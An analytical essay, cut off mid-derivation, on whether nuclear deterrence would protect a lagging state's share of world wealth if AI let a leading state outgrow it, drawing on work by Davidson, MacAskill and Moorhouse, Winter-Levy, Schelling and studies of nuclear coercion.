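# Whether nuclear deterrence protects a lagging state's share of an AI-driven economy

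## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It lets economically weak states hold out against far richer ones. The United States is much richer than Russia or North Korea, but it cannot dictate to either government on the matters that government cares about most. Since 2025, a small group of writers, most of whom study the long-run effects of AI, have asked how much this protection would matter if AI made one country's economy grow many times faster than its rivals'. A nuclear-armed rival could presumably still deter invasion, but it might end up with a negligible fraction of the world's wealth, because nearly all of that wealth would be new and would belong to somebody else.

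Here, the *leader* is the state or bloc with the most capable AI and, as a result, the fastest growth. The *laggard* is a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI and grows more slowly. The usual candidates for leader are the United States and China, and whichever fell behind would be the most important laggard. Russia is another laggard.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former director for technology and national security at the White House, gave the standard account of deterrence in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. An adversary holds back because it expects success to require too much sacrifice or to be too unlikely, or because it expects a punishment that would outweigh the gain.

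The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack only if the weapons needed to retaliate can survive it. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating nuclear strike. Governments secure it by hiding, hardening and dispersing their weapons. The United States keeps missiles in silos and on submarines and also has bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China move some of their launchers around on trucks. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who destroyed everything else but missed one submarine could still face devastating retaliation.

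When two rivals can each retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack, neither can start a nuclear war and expect to come out ahead. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes deterrence as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. A lagging state can benefit from deterrence without matching the leader's economy, provided enough of its warheads would survive an attack to make attacking it a disaster for the attacker.

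### AGI and the industrial explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on what very fast technological progress would bring, borrows a more exact test. To count as AGI, a system must perform at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

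The restriction to non-physical tasks matters because software alone cannot produce physical goods. A large gap in output between leader and laggard depends on a further step, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call the industrial explosion. In this step, physical production grows rapidly and at an accelerating rate because AI and robots can build more robots and factories. In a factory today, people either make things or supervise the machines that do, so a firm that keeps adding machines without adding people soon gets little extra output from each one. Robots controlled by capable AI could take over both jobs. The stock of mines, power plants, factories and robots could then build more of itself, and the supply of workers would no longer limit how fast it grew.

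Growth would be fairly gradual at first, since people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that output could then double every few years or even every few months, based on how quickly manufacturers now produce factories and robots. They think growth could be faster still at its peak, because some living things copy themselves in days or weeks. They also think output could grow a great deal before reaching a limit. People currently use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise that use a hundredfold.

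Tom Davidson sets out the economic path to dominance most fully in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If those economists are right, the worry about the laggard's share mostly goes away, because there would be no sudden surge of new wealth for the leader to capture.

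### Share and level

A state's *level* is the amount of output or resources it has. Its *share* is that amount as a fraction of the world total. The two can move in opposite directions. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 1.5% a year while the other grows at 3%, the slower one will produce 2.8 times as much after 70 years as it did at the start, and its people will presumably be much better off. But its share of the pair's joint output will have fallen from a half to about 26%. Nobody will have taken anything from it, and nuclear weapons have no obvious bearing on this kind of loss because there is no attack to deter.

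### The premises

The argument about the laggard's share runs like this:

1. Deterrence protects the laggard's existing holdings, meaning the territory, population, capital and government that it already controls.
2. Most future wealth lies at the growth frontier, meaning wealth that does not yet exist or belongs to nobody: new industries, unclaimed resources on Earth, and space.
3. The leader can take most of that frontier without attacking anyone.
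4. So the laggard's share of world wealth falls toward zero, even though the laggard loses nothing it had.

The argument is compatible with everything defenders of deterrence usually claim, because in this scenario the leader never crosses the laggard's border or threatens its government. Evidence that arsenals still work, such as evidence that submarines remain hard to find, therefore does not refute it. A critic would have to dispute the size of the frontier, the leader's ability to take so much of it peacefully, or the assumption that nuclear threats protect only what a state already has.

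The premise that the leader can take *most* of the frontier is also too weak to support the conclusion. The laggard's share collapses only if the leader and its partners take nearly all of the frontier. Suppose the laggard has a fifth of the world's wealth today. If the leader takes four-fifths of everything new and the laggard gets the rest, the laggard's share stays at a fifth.

A leading state could reduce a lagging state's share of an AI-driven economy by growing within its own borders or by claiming things that nobody owns. People who discuss the argument sometimes treat these two routes as one, although the obstacles to each are very different.

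Growth at home means new factories, power plants and robots on the leader's own land. No other state has a legal say in it, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's factory-building would be hard to believe. The obstacles are mostly economic. Other countries can buy, copy or steal what the leader invents, or learn about it from what the leader's scientists publish. Economists call this technological diffusion. Davidson considers several objections to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others, and diffusion is the one he finds fairly convincing. In the Forethought essay, he tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably do it, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

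A leading state could claim things nobody owns, such as sites on the high seas, inventions it could patent in enormous numbers, and above all sunlight and materials in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a technological front-runner putting huge solar farms on the high seas or in orbit, where rivals would struggle to challenge them even if the law remained unclear. Other states have standing to object to such claims because they might have used the same resources themselves. How much the leader gets would depend on the law, on who can physically reach the resource, and on whether other states try to stop it.

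Davidson argues that a country can make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources outside its territory. A country that is far ahead will eventually reach the limits of what technology allows and stop growing, while the others keep growing and catch up. But suppose that the leader, while it still produces 90% of world output, divides the solar system with the other countries in proportion to output. It would then own 90% of those resources permanently, and the others could never close the gap, even if they mastered all of its technology.

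### The arithmetic of the share

A short formula puts the premises together. Let h be the laggard's share of today's wealth, F the size of the frontier as a multiple of today's wealth, and φ the fraction of the frontier that the laggard gets. Its eventual share S is then

S = (h + φF) / (1 + F)

The top line is the laggard's final wealth and the bottom line is the whole world's, with today's total world wealth counted as 1.

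Suppose a laggard holds a fifth of today's wealth (h = 0.2) and the frontier is nine times as large as all existing wealth (F = 9). The frontier would then make the world ten times as rich. At the historical pace Davidson cites, about one doubling every 30 years, this would take about a century. At one doubling a year, his estimate for physical capital soon after AGI, it would take three years and four months.

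If the laggard gets none of the frontier, its share falls from 20% to 0.2/10, or 2%, but it is as rich as it is today. If it gets 5% of the frontier, its share falls to (0.2 + 0.45)/10, or 6.5%, but it is more than three times as rich as today. If it gets 20%, its share stays at (0.2 + 1.8)/10, or 20%, and it is ten times as rich.

Larger frontiers push the share toward φ:

| Size of the frontier (F) | Share if φ = 0 | Share if φ = 0.05 | Share if φ = 0.2 |
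|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 9 | 2% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 99 | 0.2% | 5.15% | 20% |
| 999 | 0.02% | 5.02% | 20% |

Subtracting φ from both sides gives S − φ = (h − φ)/(1 + F). As F grows, the right-hand side approaches zero, so S tends to φ whatever h was. With F = 9, an extra percentage point of today's wealth adds a tenth of a point to the laggard's final share, while an extra point of the frontier adds nine-tenths. A laggard that doubled its holdings tomorrow, from 20% of the world's wealth to 40%, would still finish with only 4% if it got none of what came after.

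The dispute is therefore about φ. Deterrence, as usually understood, protects h, which matters less to the laggard's share the larger the frontier is. Whether the world becomes a hundred or a thousand times richer matters little by comparison. If the laggard gets 5% of the frontier, the difference between these outcomes changes its share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The value of φ is uncertain. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world GDP could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. One might expect it to get 60%, especially if the others foresee where a larger grab would leave them. A laggard with a fifth of world output would then take a fifth of the new resources and lose no ground. But being first might bring advantages out of proportion to a country's size, or the leader might talk the others out of resisting by persuading them that it would respect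 their sovereignty. Davidson leaves the question open. Even a proportional division would depend on the sizes of the economies when it took place, which could differ a great deal from today's. A laggard that had already slipped from 20% of world output to 5%, because the leader had grown so fast at home, would get φ = 0.05.

The frontier includes both new industry on Earth and unowned resources in space. Suppose new industry comes to four times today's wealth and unowned resources to five times. A laggard that owns a fifth of today's wealth and copies well might get a fifth of the new industry but nothing in space. Its final share would be (0.2 + 0.8)/10, or 10%. If the unowned resources were worth 95 times today's wealth, its share would fall to 1%. A laggard that got none of the new industry but a fifth of these larger unowned resources would finish with 19.2%. Less than a billionth of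 the Sun's energy reaches Earth, as Davidson points out, so unowned resources could in principle be far larger than in any of these examples.

The formula crudely treats wealth as a single quantity and assumes that existing holdings keep their value. Cheap robot-made goods might put the laggard's old factories out of business, or a boom in the leader's economy might make the laggard's land and minerals more valuable. The formula also doesn't define which wealth belongs to the laggard. Its citizens might own shares in the leader's companies, and Davidson raises the possibility that much of the new manufacturing would take place outside the leading country even if the leader's firms collected the profits. Counting wealth by location could therefore give a rather different value of φ from counting it by ownership.

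### Where the argument came from

Most of this literature starts from the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other areas "sufficient to enable" the leading actor "to achieve complete world domination". The definition doesn't specify how the actor would achieve this. Readers have mostly assumed it would be through military superiority, in which case a rival's nuclear arsenal is an obvious obstacle.

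In a March 2025 passage on the governance of space, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a way to get around a nuclear arsenal. They argue that a country or company that reached off-world resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material one. It could come to "utterly dominate others without ever engaging in military actions", and could do so without making anyone worse off in absolute terms. Other countries' shares of the economy could therefore shrink even if their absolute wealth did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, whose territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and which still draws much of its power from the land it acquired then. Russia is a good example of a temporary advantage becoming durable but a poor model for peaceful expansion, because people already lived on that land and, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, better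 military technology helped Russia take it. The comparison with space holds only if expansion there would displace nobody.

In August 2025 Davidson devoted an essay to the economic version. He used Bostrom's definition and asked whether the leader in AI could meet it by outgrowing everyone else, without aggression and without breaking any international norm. His first argument was that an initial lead would widen if growth kept accelerating, and his second concerned the seizure of unclaimed resources. He was unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States, or a bloc around it, from passing 90% of world GDP. He thought the most likely way to pass that share was for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

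RAND, an American research organisation, later published a more formal treatment, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026). It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Thousands of simulations over a wide range of assumptions produced two robust patterns. In one, diffusion and slow investment erode an early lead. In the other, feedbacks pass a threshold and even a modest lead compounds until the follower can no longer compete. Self-improving AI is sufficient for this second outcome but not necessary, because a leader can also reach it by learning from wide use of its AI and reinvesting the profits in hardware. Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, so the simulations show what could happen under favourable conditions, without estimating how likely it is. Their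 plausible outcomes for the laggard include values of φ close to parity and values close to zero.

### Winter-Levy's objection and Davidson's reply

Davidson had acknowledged that his essay set aside military questions, including whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes on AI and nuclear deterrence with Lalwani, objected to that omission. Davidson later posted his correspondence with Winter-Levy in the essay's comments.

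Winter-Levy disputed that outgrowing the world would yield a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that nuclear deterrence, as long as it holds, constrains the leader no matter how rich AI makes the country. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has nothing like complete domination over either. Before nuclear weapons, he argued, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy, because a large economy could pay for large and modern forces. A second-strike capability ended that dependence. The leader's economy could therefore grow explosively and still give it rather little power to impose its will on a nuclear-armed laggard.

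Davidson conceded that this was an oversight in the essay and gave two answers. The first was that outgrowing the world would be enough to control civilisation's long-run future. He argued that people will eventually settle space, and that countries such as Russia and North Korea will then hold a tiny fraction of all resources. If the United States controlled everything except a few countries on Earth, it would dominate the long run completely. He admitted that this differed somewhat from the definition he had borrowed from Bostrom. His second answer was that so large an economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader remove its rivals' second-strike capability. He called this more speculative and said the essay should at least have discussed it. Another commenter went further than Davidson and argued that a leader whose industry lay mostly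 off Earth would have little to fear from a nuclear attack on its home territory.

Winter-Levy has the stronger argument about the definition of complete world domination, since a leader that owns 99.9% of everything but cannot give orders to Pyongyang does not have it. But Davidson's first answer does not depend on that definition. Davidson grants that the laggard's government and territory stay safe, but denies that their safety matters much to the overall distribution of wealth and influence. In the formula, Winter-Levy shows that h is secure and Davidson replies that h is small relative to F, and both can be right. Davidson's second answer differs in claiming that h itself is in danger, and someone who rejects it can still accept the first.

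Winter-Levy returned to the subject on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, when the host asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce its nuclear peers by economic or other non-nuclear means. He allowed that new technologies might provide a way around nuclear weapons, but pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea and still have very limited ability to coerce it "on issues they care about significantly". This is good evidence about coercion but weaker evidence about economic shares, because the same decades in which North Korea defied its enemies left it with a minute fraction of the world economy, and its bomb did nothing to prevent that.

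His qualification about issues that a state cares about does leave the laggard an opening, however. Territory and regime survival are the standard examples, but the list is not limited to them. A government that saw its country becoming insignificant might come to care about the leader's solar farms as much as about its own border. If it could then make a nuclear threat over them that the leader believed, deterrence would affect φ as well as h, and the leader could no longer count on taking the frontier in peace.

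## What nuclear threats can and cannot protect

The argument's first premise is that deterrence protects what the lagging state already holds. This is easy to accept for a capital city but harder for a distant naval base, even though the state could retaliate with the same missiles in either case. A government that fires nuclear weapons at a rival with a second-strike capability should expect to lose its own cities in return. Its threat therefore works only if the rival believes it might fire anyway, which depends heavily on what is at stake.

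### Which threats people believe

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that opponents readily believe, threats that a government must work to make believable, and threats that will look like bluffs whatever it does. He put defence of the homeland in the first group. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first checked whether this was the best policy. Declaring war on Germany for attacking Poland, by contrast, was a policy choice, and an opponent can doubt beforehand that a government will make such a choice.

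Whether a threat is believed also depends on what it demands. Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence, Schelling's word, uses one to make someone act, stop or give something back. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* trace the difference to timing, initiative and monitoring. A government that wants to deter can lay a tripwire and wait indefinitely, because the opponent has to make the next move. A government that wants to compel has to set a deadline, start applying pressure and check whether the opponent is complying. Giving in to a compellent threat is also more humiliating, because the state has to publicly withdraw its troops or dismantle its missiles, whereas a deterred state does nothing and can say it never meant to attack.

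Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed rival are also hard to believe, because carrying one out would be close to suicide. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the drop, where the footing is worse, and each step makes it more likely that both will fall. The climber who cares more about winning the argument will presumably go further. Governments can take a similar risk by putting nuclear forces on alert or moving missiles forward, accepting a larger chance of a nuclear war they don't intend.

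### Why resolve counts for more than wealth

The political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, or even limited nuclear damage. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

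A simple calculation shows that wealth helps little in such an auction. Suppose a government has holdings worth H and is in a dispute over something worth V. If it stands firm, the crisis ends with probability p in a war that destroys everything it has, and otherwise the rival backs down.

If V is already part of the government's holdings, conceding leaves it with H − V, while standing firm gives it (1 − p)H on average. It does better by standing firm as long as

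p < V / H

If the government is trying to acquire V, conceding leaves it with H, and standing firm gives it (1 − p)(H + V) on average. Its limit is then

p < V / (H + V)

A defender with holdings of 10 would accept up to a 10% risk of destruction to keep something worth 1. An equally rich challenger would accept up to 9.1% to take it. A challenger 15 times as rich, with holdings of 150, would accept only about 0.7%, because it has much more to lose. If the dispute is over everything the defender has, the defender would accept any risk short of certain destruction, while an equally rich challenger would accept up to 50%.

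These percentages are not forecasts. The calculation treats millions of deaths as a loss of property, and real governments would tolerate only far smaller risks. A richer state might also value the same prize more highly, but the calculation counts wealth only as something to lose. Wealth can also help a state, mainly by paying for conventional forces strong enough to win without nuclear threats. The weaker side would then have to care enough about the prize to turn the fight into a nuclear crisis.

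The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that mutual second-strike capability favours the side defending the status quo. In the calculation, the defender of a small stake has only a slight edge over an equally rich challenger, but Jervis's reasoning implies a larger one. People usually run greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something of the same value, and the challenger has to make the first move that endangers everyone. If both sides understand this, the challenger will expect resistance and often won't try. However, both sides have to agree on which of them is the defender.

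### The record of threats

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and the book chapter *Standoffs* (2017). They used a list of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. Some demands came from several states at once, so the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

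Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. They compared raw success rates, then fitted a statistical model that accounted for the stakes, the conventional military balance, past conflict between the two states, and shows of force during the crisis.

| Comparison | Nuclear challenger | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats, against non-nuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
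| Challenger has the only nuclear weapons, against all other threats | 16% | 33% |
| Model estimate, against non-nuclear challengers | 29% | 41% |
| Model estimate for non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

Nuclear states did somewhat worse in the raw figures. In the model, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results held up when Sechser and Fuhrmann measured nuclear strength by arsenal size or the margin over the target, and when they counted partial compliance and threats that led to fewer than 100 deaths as successes.

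Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to obtaining most of what states demand. A state cannot use a nuclear strike to seize a city intact, rescue hostages or find a terrorist leader. Using the weapons would also bring an enormous international backlash, and the survival of the state making the demand is rarely at stake. Iran did not release the embassy hostages in 1979 despite the American nuclear arsenal, and Egypt did not reopen the Suez Canal in 1956 despite Britain's.

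The same data suggest that most leaders with nuclear weapons avoid the kind of risk-taking Schelling described. Nuclear challengers made some show of force in 78% of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states do worse because they make harder demands. They found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that states usually care about most, against 72% for other states. But this check does not account for how much of the disputed issue each state demands, a problem raised in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Suppose strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states get three times as much. If nuclear weapons encourage governments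 to ask for more, comparing success rates could miss most of the weapons' effect.

Matthew Kroenig reached a very different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons (52 observations) and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength. He accepts that resolve decides nuclear crises, and argues that a state with more warheads is willing to run more risk because it expects to suffer less than its rival if the crisis ends in war.

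Kroenig's 52 observations are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, describe them as 26 disputes between pairs of states and report that his result disappears under other reasonable statistical models. Sechser and Fuhrmann object to the database of international crises he used, because about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and Moscow denounced the operation. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country had tried to coerce the other. It also counts victories won by fighting, which are not evidence that a threat worked.

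The strategist Charles Glaser also raised a theoretical objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book. He argued that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case that superiority means little when each side can destroy the other. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent and its use of history selective.

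Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset includes states with and without nuclear weapons, so it can show whether nuclear states get more compliance with military demands. Kroenig's includes only nuclear states, so it can show which side tends to come out ahead in a crisis between two of them, but not how they compare with non-nuclear states. It also cannot show whether threats produced the result. Neither dataset can show how well nuclear threats work, because most of the crises in both involved no such threats.

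In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) counted only compellent demands backed by an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They found ten since 1945, in nine cases, and judged that about 30% had succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With only ten demands, reclassifying one outcome would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

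The military balance often fails to predict who wins because governments that care little about a dispute, or are much too weak, usually give in before it becomes a nuclear crisis. Those that remain tend to be well matched in commitment and strength, so the result depends on what each learns about the other during the crisis. A nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target entered the conflict without allowing for it. Downes and Glaser keep this distinction between anticipated and surprise threats in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the published version of the study.

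This record is mostly reassuring for the laggard about what it already has. A leader with a bigger arsenal or economy cannot reliably use either to make the laggard obey. Kroenig's finding is the main reason for caution, since a much richer leader could presumably build many more warheads. But the finding is fragile, and it concerns crises in general rather than demands for a rival's territory.

### What the loser of an AI race would keep

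Goldstein and Salib applied this reasoning to a race for AGI in March 2025. They argue that if AGI does not break deterrence, the winner will not rule the world, because the loser could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion. But the loser could not use nuclear threats to protect its interests everywhere else. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, and Americans would not have risked a Russian nuclear strike over it.

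Nuclear powers generally don't use their nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win them. Goldstein and Salib think AGI could give the state that has it a large advantage in these wars. That state might then start more of them without greatly raising the risk of nuclear war, provided it left other nuclear states' territory alone. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own soil, but it would lose the ability to police the world. For example, it probably could not make China believe that it would start a nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

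This argument narrows the first premise. A state's arsenal protects its factories and farmland at home, but may not protect its mines, ports and investments abroad. Losing those foreign assets would have only a small effect on its final share. Suppose a laggard has a fifth of the world's wealth, a quarter of it abroad, and the frontier is nine times as large as all existing wealth. If the laggard gets none of the frontier, its final share is 2% with its foreign assets and 1.5% without them. The South China Sea example is more worrying for the laggard, because several states dispute who owns what there, which is closer to the situation on the frontier than an invasion of a state's homeland is.

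Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize what the lagging state keeps. Winter-Levy argues that wealth gives a country little leverage over a nuclear-armed state because of what he called, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the "balance of nerves". A nuclear-armed state pressed on a vital issue can respond with steps that raise the risk of nuclear war, including accidental war, and this limits how far a rival can coerce it.

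Winter-Levy says economic sanctions, information operations and cyber operations have an extremely mixed record against nuclear-armed states, and calls even that description generous. Technological superiority has also failed to make countries without nuclear weapons obey, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Fearon agrees that growth from AGI would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed state, but the leader's better weapons could still decide the outcome in marginal territory that the state cares less about. So the first premise holds for the homeland and the government, provided the laggard's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, and it weakens as the stakes become less vital.

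### A frontier without a status quo

Schelling's tripwire and Jervis's advantage for the defender work best when the status quo is clear, as it is at a border that soldiers either have or have not crossed. The growth frontier has no such line, because the wealth there either does not exist yet or belongs to nobody. A laggard that wanted to protect its future share by deterrence would have to name the act it forbids, detect whether the leader had committed it, and convince the leader that the laggard would punish it.

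When the leader builds a robot factory on its own land, the laggard has no particular reason to object to that factory rather than the one before it. It objects to the total number of factories, which grows in small steps. If the laggard has a fifth of the world's wealth, world wealth doubles every year, and the leader and its partners get all the growth, the laggard's share falls from 20% to about 18.9% after one month, though its own wealth has not changed. At the historical pace of one doubling every 30 years, its share would fall only to about 19.96%. At either pace, the laggard's government would struggle to explain why that particular month justified risking a nuclear attack on its cities.

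The laggard could instead choose a threshold, such as a maximum number of factories or amount of computing power. It could probably see the factories. Winter-Levy says a rival would notice the large physical changes from an industrial explosion, but might not notice the leader making better use of data it already collects. Satellites would reveal much less about how productive the AI inside a factory was, which might matter more than the number of factories.

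Punishment is the hardest part. States already build what they like at home, so an order to stop would be compellence, and the leader would have to obey it for as long as the laggard cared about its share. None of the demands that Sechser and Fuhrmann list for nuclear-armed challengers after 1945 asked a rival to stop growing. The nearest precedent is the successful American demand in 1970 that the Soviet Union stop building a submarine base in Cuba. But that was a single military site close to American shores and far from Soviet soil, and Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear threat in the crisis, even an implied one. The case offers little support for a threat against ordinary industry inside the leader's borders.

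A claim on an unowned asteroid is somewhat better suited to protection by a nuclear threat. The asteroid can be identified by its name and orbit, and the laggard could announce before anyone arrived that nobody may take it. Rocket launches are hard to hide, but it might be difficult to tell a scientific visit from the start of mining.

Whether this announcement is deterrence depends on how one defines the status quo. If the asteroid belongs to nobody, the leader changes the status quo by taking it, and the laggard is the defender. If anyone may use what they can reach, the laggard changes the status quo by forbidding this, and the leader is defending a freedom it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann note that this confusion is common because states in a dispute often disagree about the legitimate status quo. They therefore counted a threat as compellent only if it demanded a material change.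 By that test, a warning to stay away from an untouched asteroid is deterrent, and an order to leave a working mine is compellent.

Delay therefore weakens the laggard's bargaining position as well as losing it time. Before the leader arrives, the laggard can lay a tripwire. Once the leader has taken possession, the laggard has to demand that it give something up, and the advantage Jervis describes belongs to the side in possession. The leader's nuclear weapons would then help protect its new holdings, at least to the extent that it cared about them.

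The stakes do not clearly favour the leader, however. Suppose the frontier is nine times today's wealth, and the laggard, again with a fifth of today's wealth, hopes for a fifth of the frontier. If it could fight for that whole share at once, then by the calculation above it should accept up to a 90% risk of destruction. No sane government would accept that risk to become ten times richer, since a tenth unit of wealth is worth much less to its people than the first. But if the leader takes the frontier in a thousand equal steps, the laggard should accept a risk of at most about 0.9% for its share of each step. The leader, with four-fifths of today's wealth, should accept only about 0.2% for that same share. The laggard might therefore care more about any one dispute, relative to what it has to lose.

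The laggard lacks an easy way to use this. The leader can carry on peacefully with its work, while the laggard has to start a nuclear crisis over an empty asteroid. Burning the leader's cities over a mine would not be a credible threat. Destroying the mining equipment would be a more believable punishment, if the laggard could reach it. The laggard could also declare that it would treat the first asteroid as if it were the whole frontier, but the leader might reasonably doubt that it would do so.

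Winter-Levy and Lalwani's upper bound on coercion does not settle whether deterrence protects the laggard's share, because a leader can outgrow the laggard without coercing it. Suppose again that the frontier is worth nine times today's wealth and the laggard gets none of it. If deterrence stops the leader from extracting anything, the laggard's share of the world's wealth still falls from 20% to 2%. If deterrence failed and the leader extorted half of what the laggard owned, that share would fall to 1%. Preventing the extortion would matter enormously to the laggard's people, but it would preserve only one percentage point of the laggard's share.

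In this scenario the laggard must do the coercing. To keep its share, it must get the leader to build less, leave resources unclaimed, or hand some over, and once the expansion is under way all of these are compellent demands. The difficulty of compellence protects the laggard from the leader, but it also makes the laggard's own demands harder to enforce. Downes and Glaser think nuclear compellence can still succeed when the state making the threat has very large interests at stake and can convince its opponent of this during the crisis. They also cite work by Fanlo and Sukin, who argue that weak states with small arsenals make the more credible threats, because those that cared less would have conceded earlier. The laggard would still have to convince the leader that its stakes were that large, even though the leader had not attacked it and could point out that it was no poorer than before.

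## How a lead in AI could become most of world output

A leader can raise its share of world output only by growing faster than the rest of the world. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, however much richer one is at the start. For example, if American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, then in 300 years both will have grown about a thousandfold, and American output will still be eight times British output.

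Growth in recent history has been roughly exponential in this way. In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that AI could make it superexponential, so that the growth rate itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. The economy furthest along would then always grow faster than the others. He calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument.

### Why growth might speed up

Building more machines has contributed fairly little to growth so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that capital receives only around a quarter of all earnings, and that most modern growth in incomes came from better methods rather than more equipment. In an industrial explosion, an economy could spend its output on chips and robots that do what workers do, so more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output.

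This loop makes growth fast, but it doesn't by itself make growth accelerate. A stock of robots and factories that always takes two years to copy itself grows exponentially, at a constant rate. For growth to accelerate, the economy must get better at copying itself as it gets bigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this because doubling an industrial base that makes both robots and AI chips would double both the number of factories and the number of AIs looking for ways to run them better. If the extra AIs find any improvements, output more than doubles.

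Davidson uses a simple equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output, so that an economy half as big again grows half as fast again:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size raises the growth rate. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1.5 and the laggard with 1, and k is the same for both.

| kt | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Ratio | Laggard's share |
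|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 | 14% |
| 0.65 | 60 | 2.9 | 21 | 4.5% |

The laggard nearly triples its output but falls from 40% of the total to 4.5%. At kt = 2/3 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so at best it describes a period before growth meets some physical limit. A weaker link between size and growth would also widen the gap, but it would take longer. The equation also assumes that the two economies neither trade with nor learn from each other, and most objections to Davidson's argument concern that assumption.

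### What a few months' lag costs

In this example the laggard follows the same path as the leader, but later. It reaches an output of 1.5, where the leader began, at kt = 1/3, and it reaches every higher level with the same delay. The gap between their outputs widens because the leader's output grows by more and more over a delay of that length.

This suggests a simpler rule, which does not depend on Davidson's particular equation. Suppose two states are on the same growth path, the laggard is behind by a time L, and output doubles in a time D. The leader has doubled its output L/D times since it was where the laggard is now, so

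laggard's share of their joint output = 1 / (1 + 2^(L/D))

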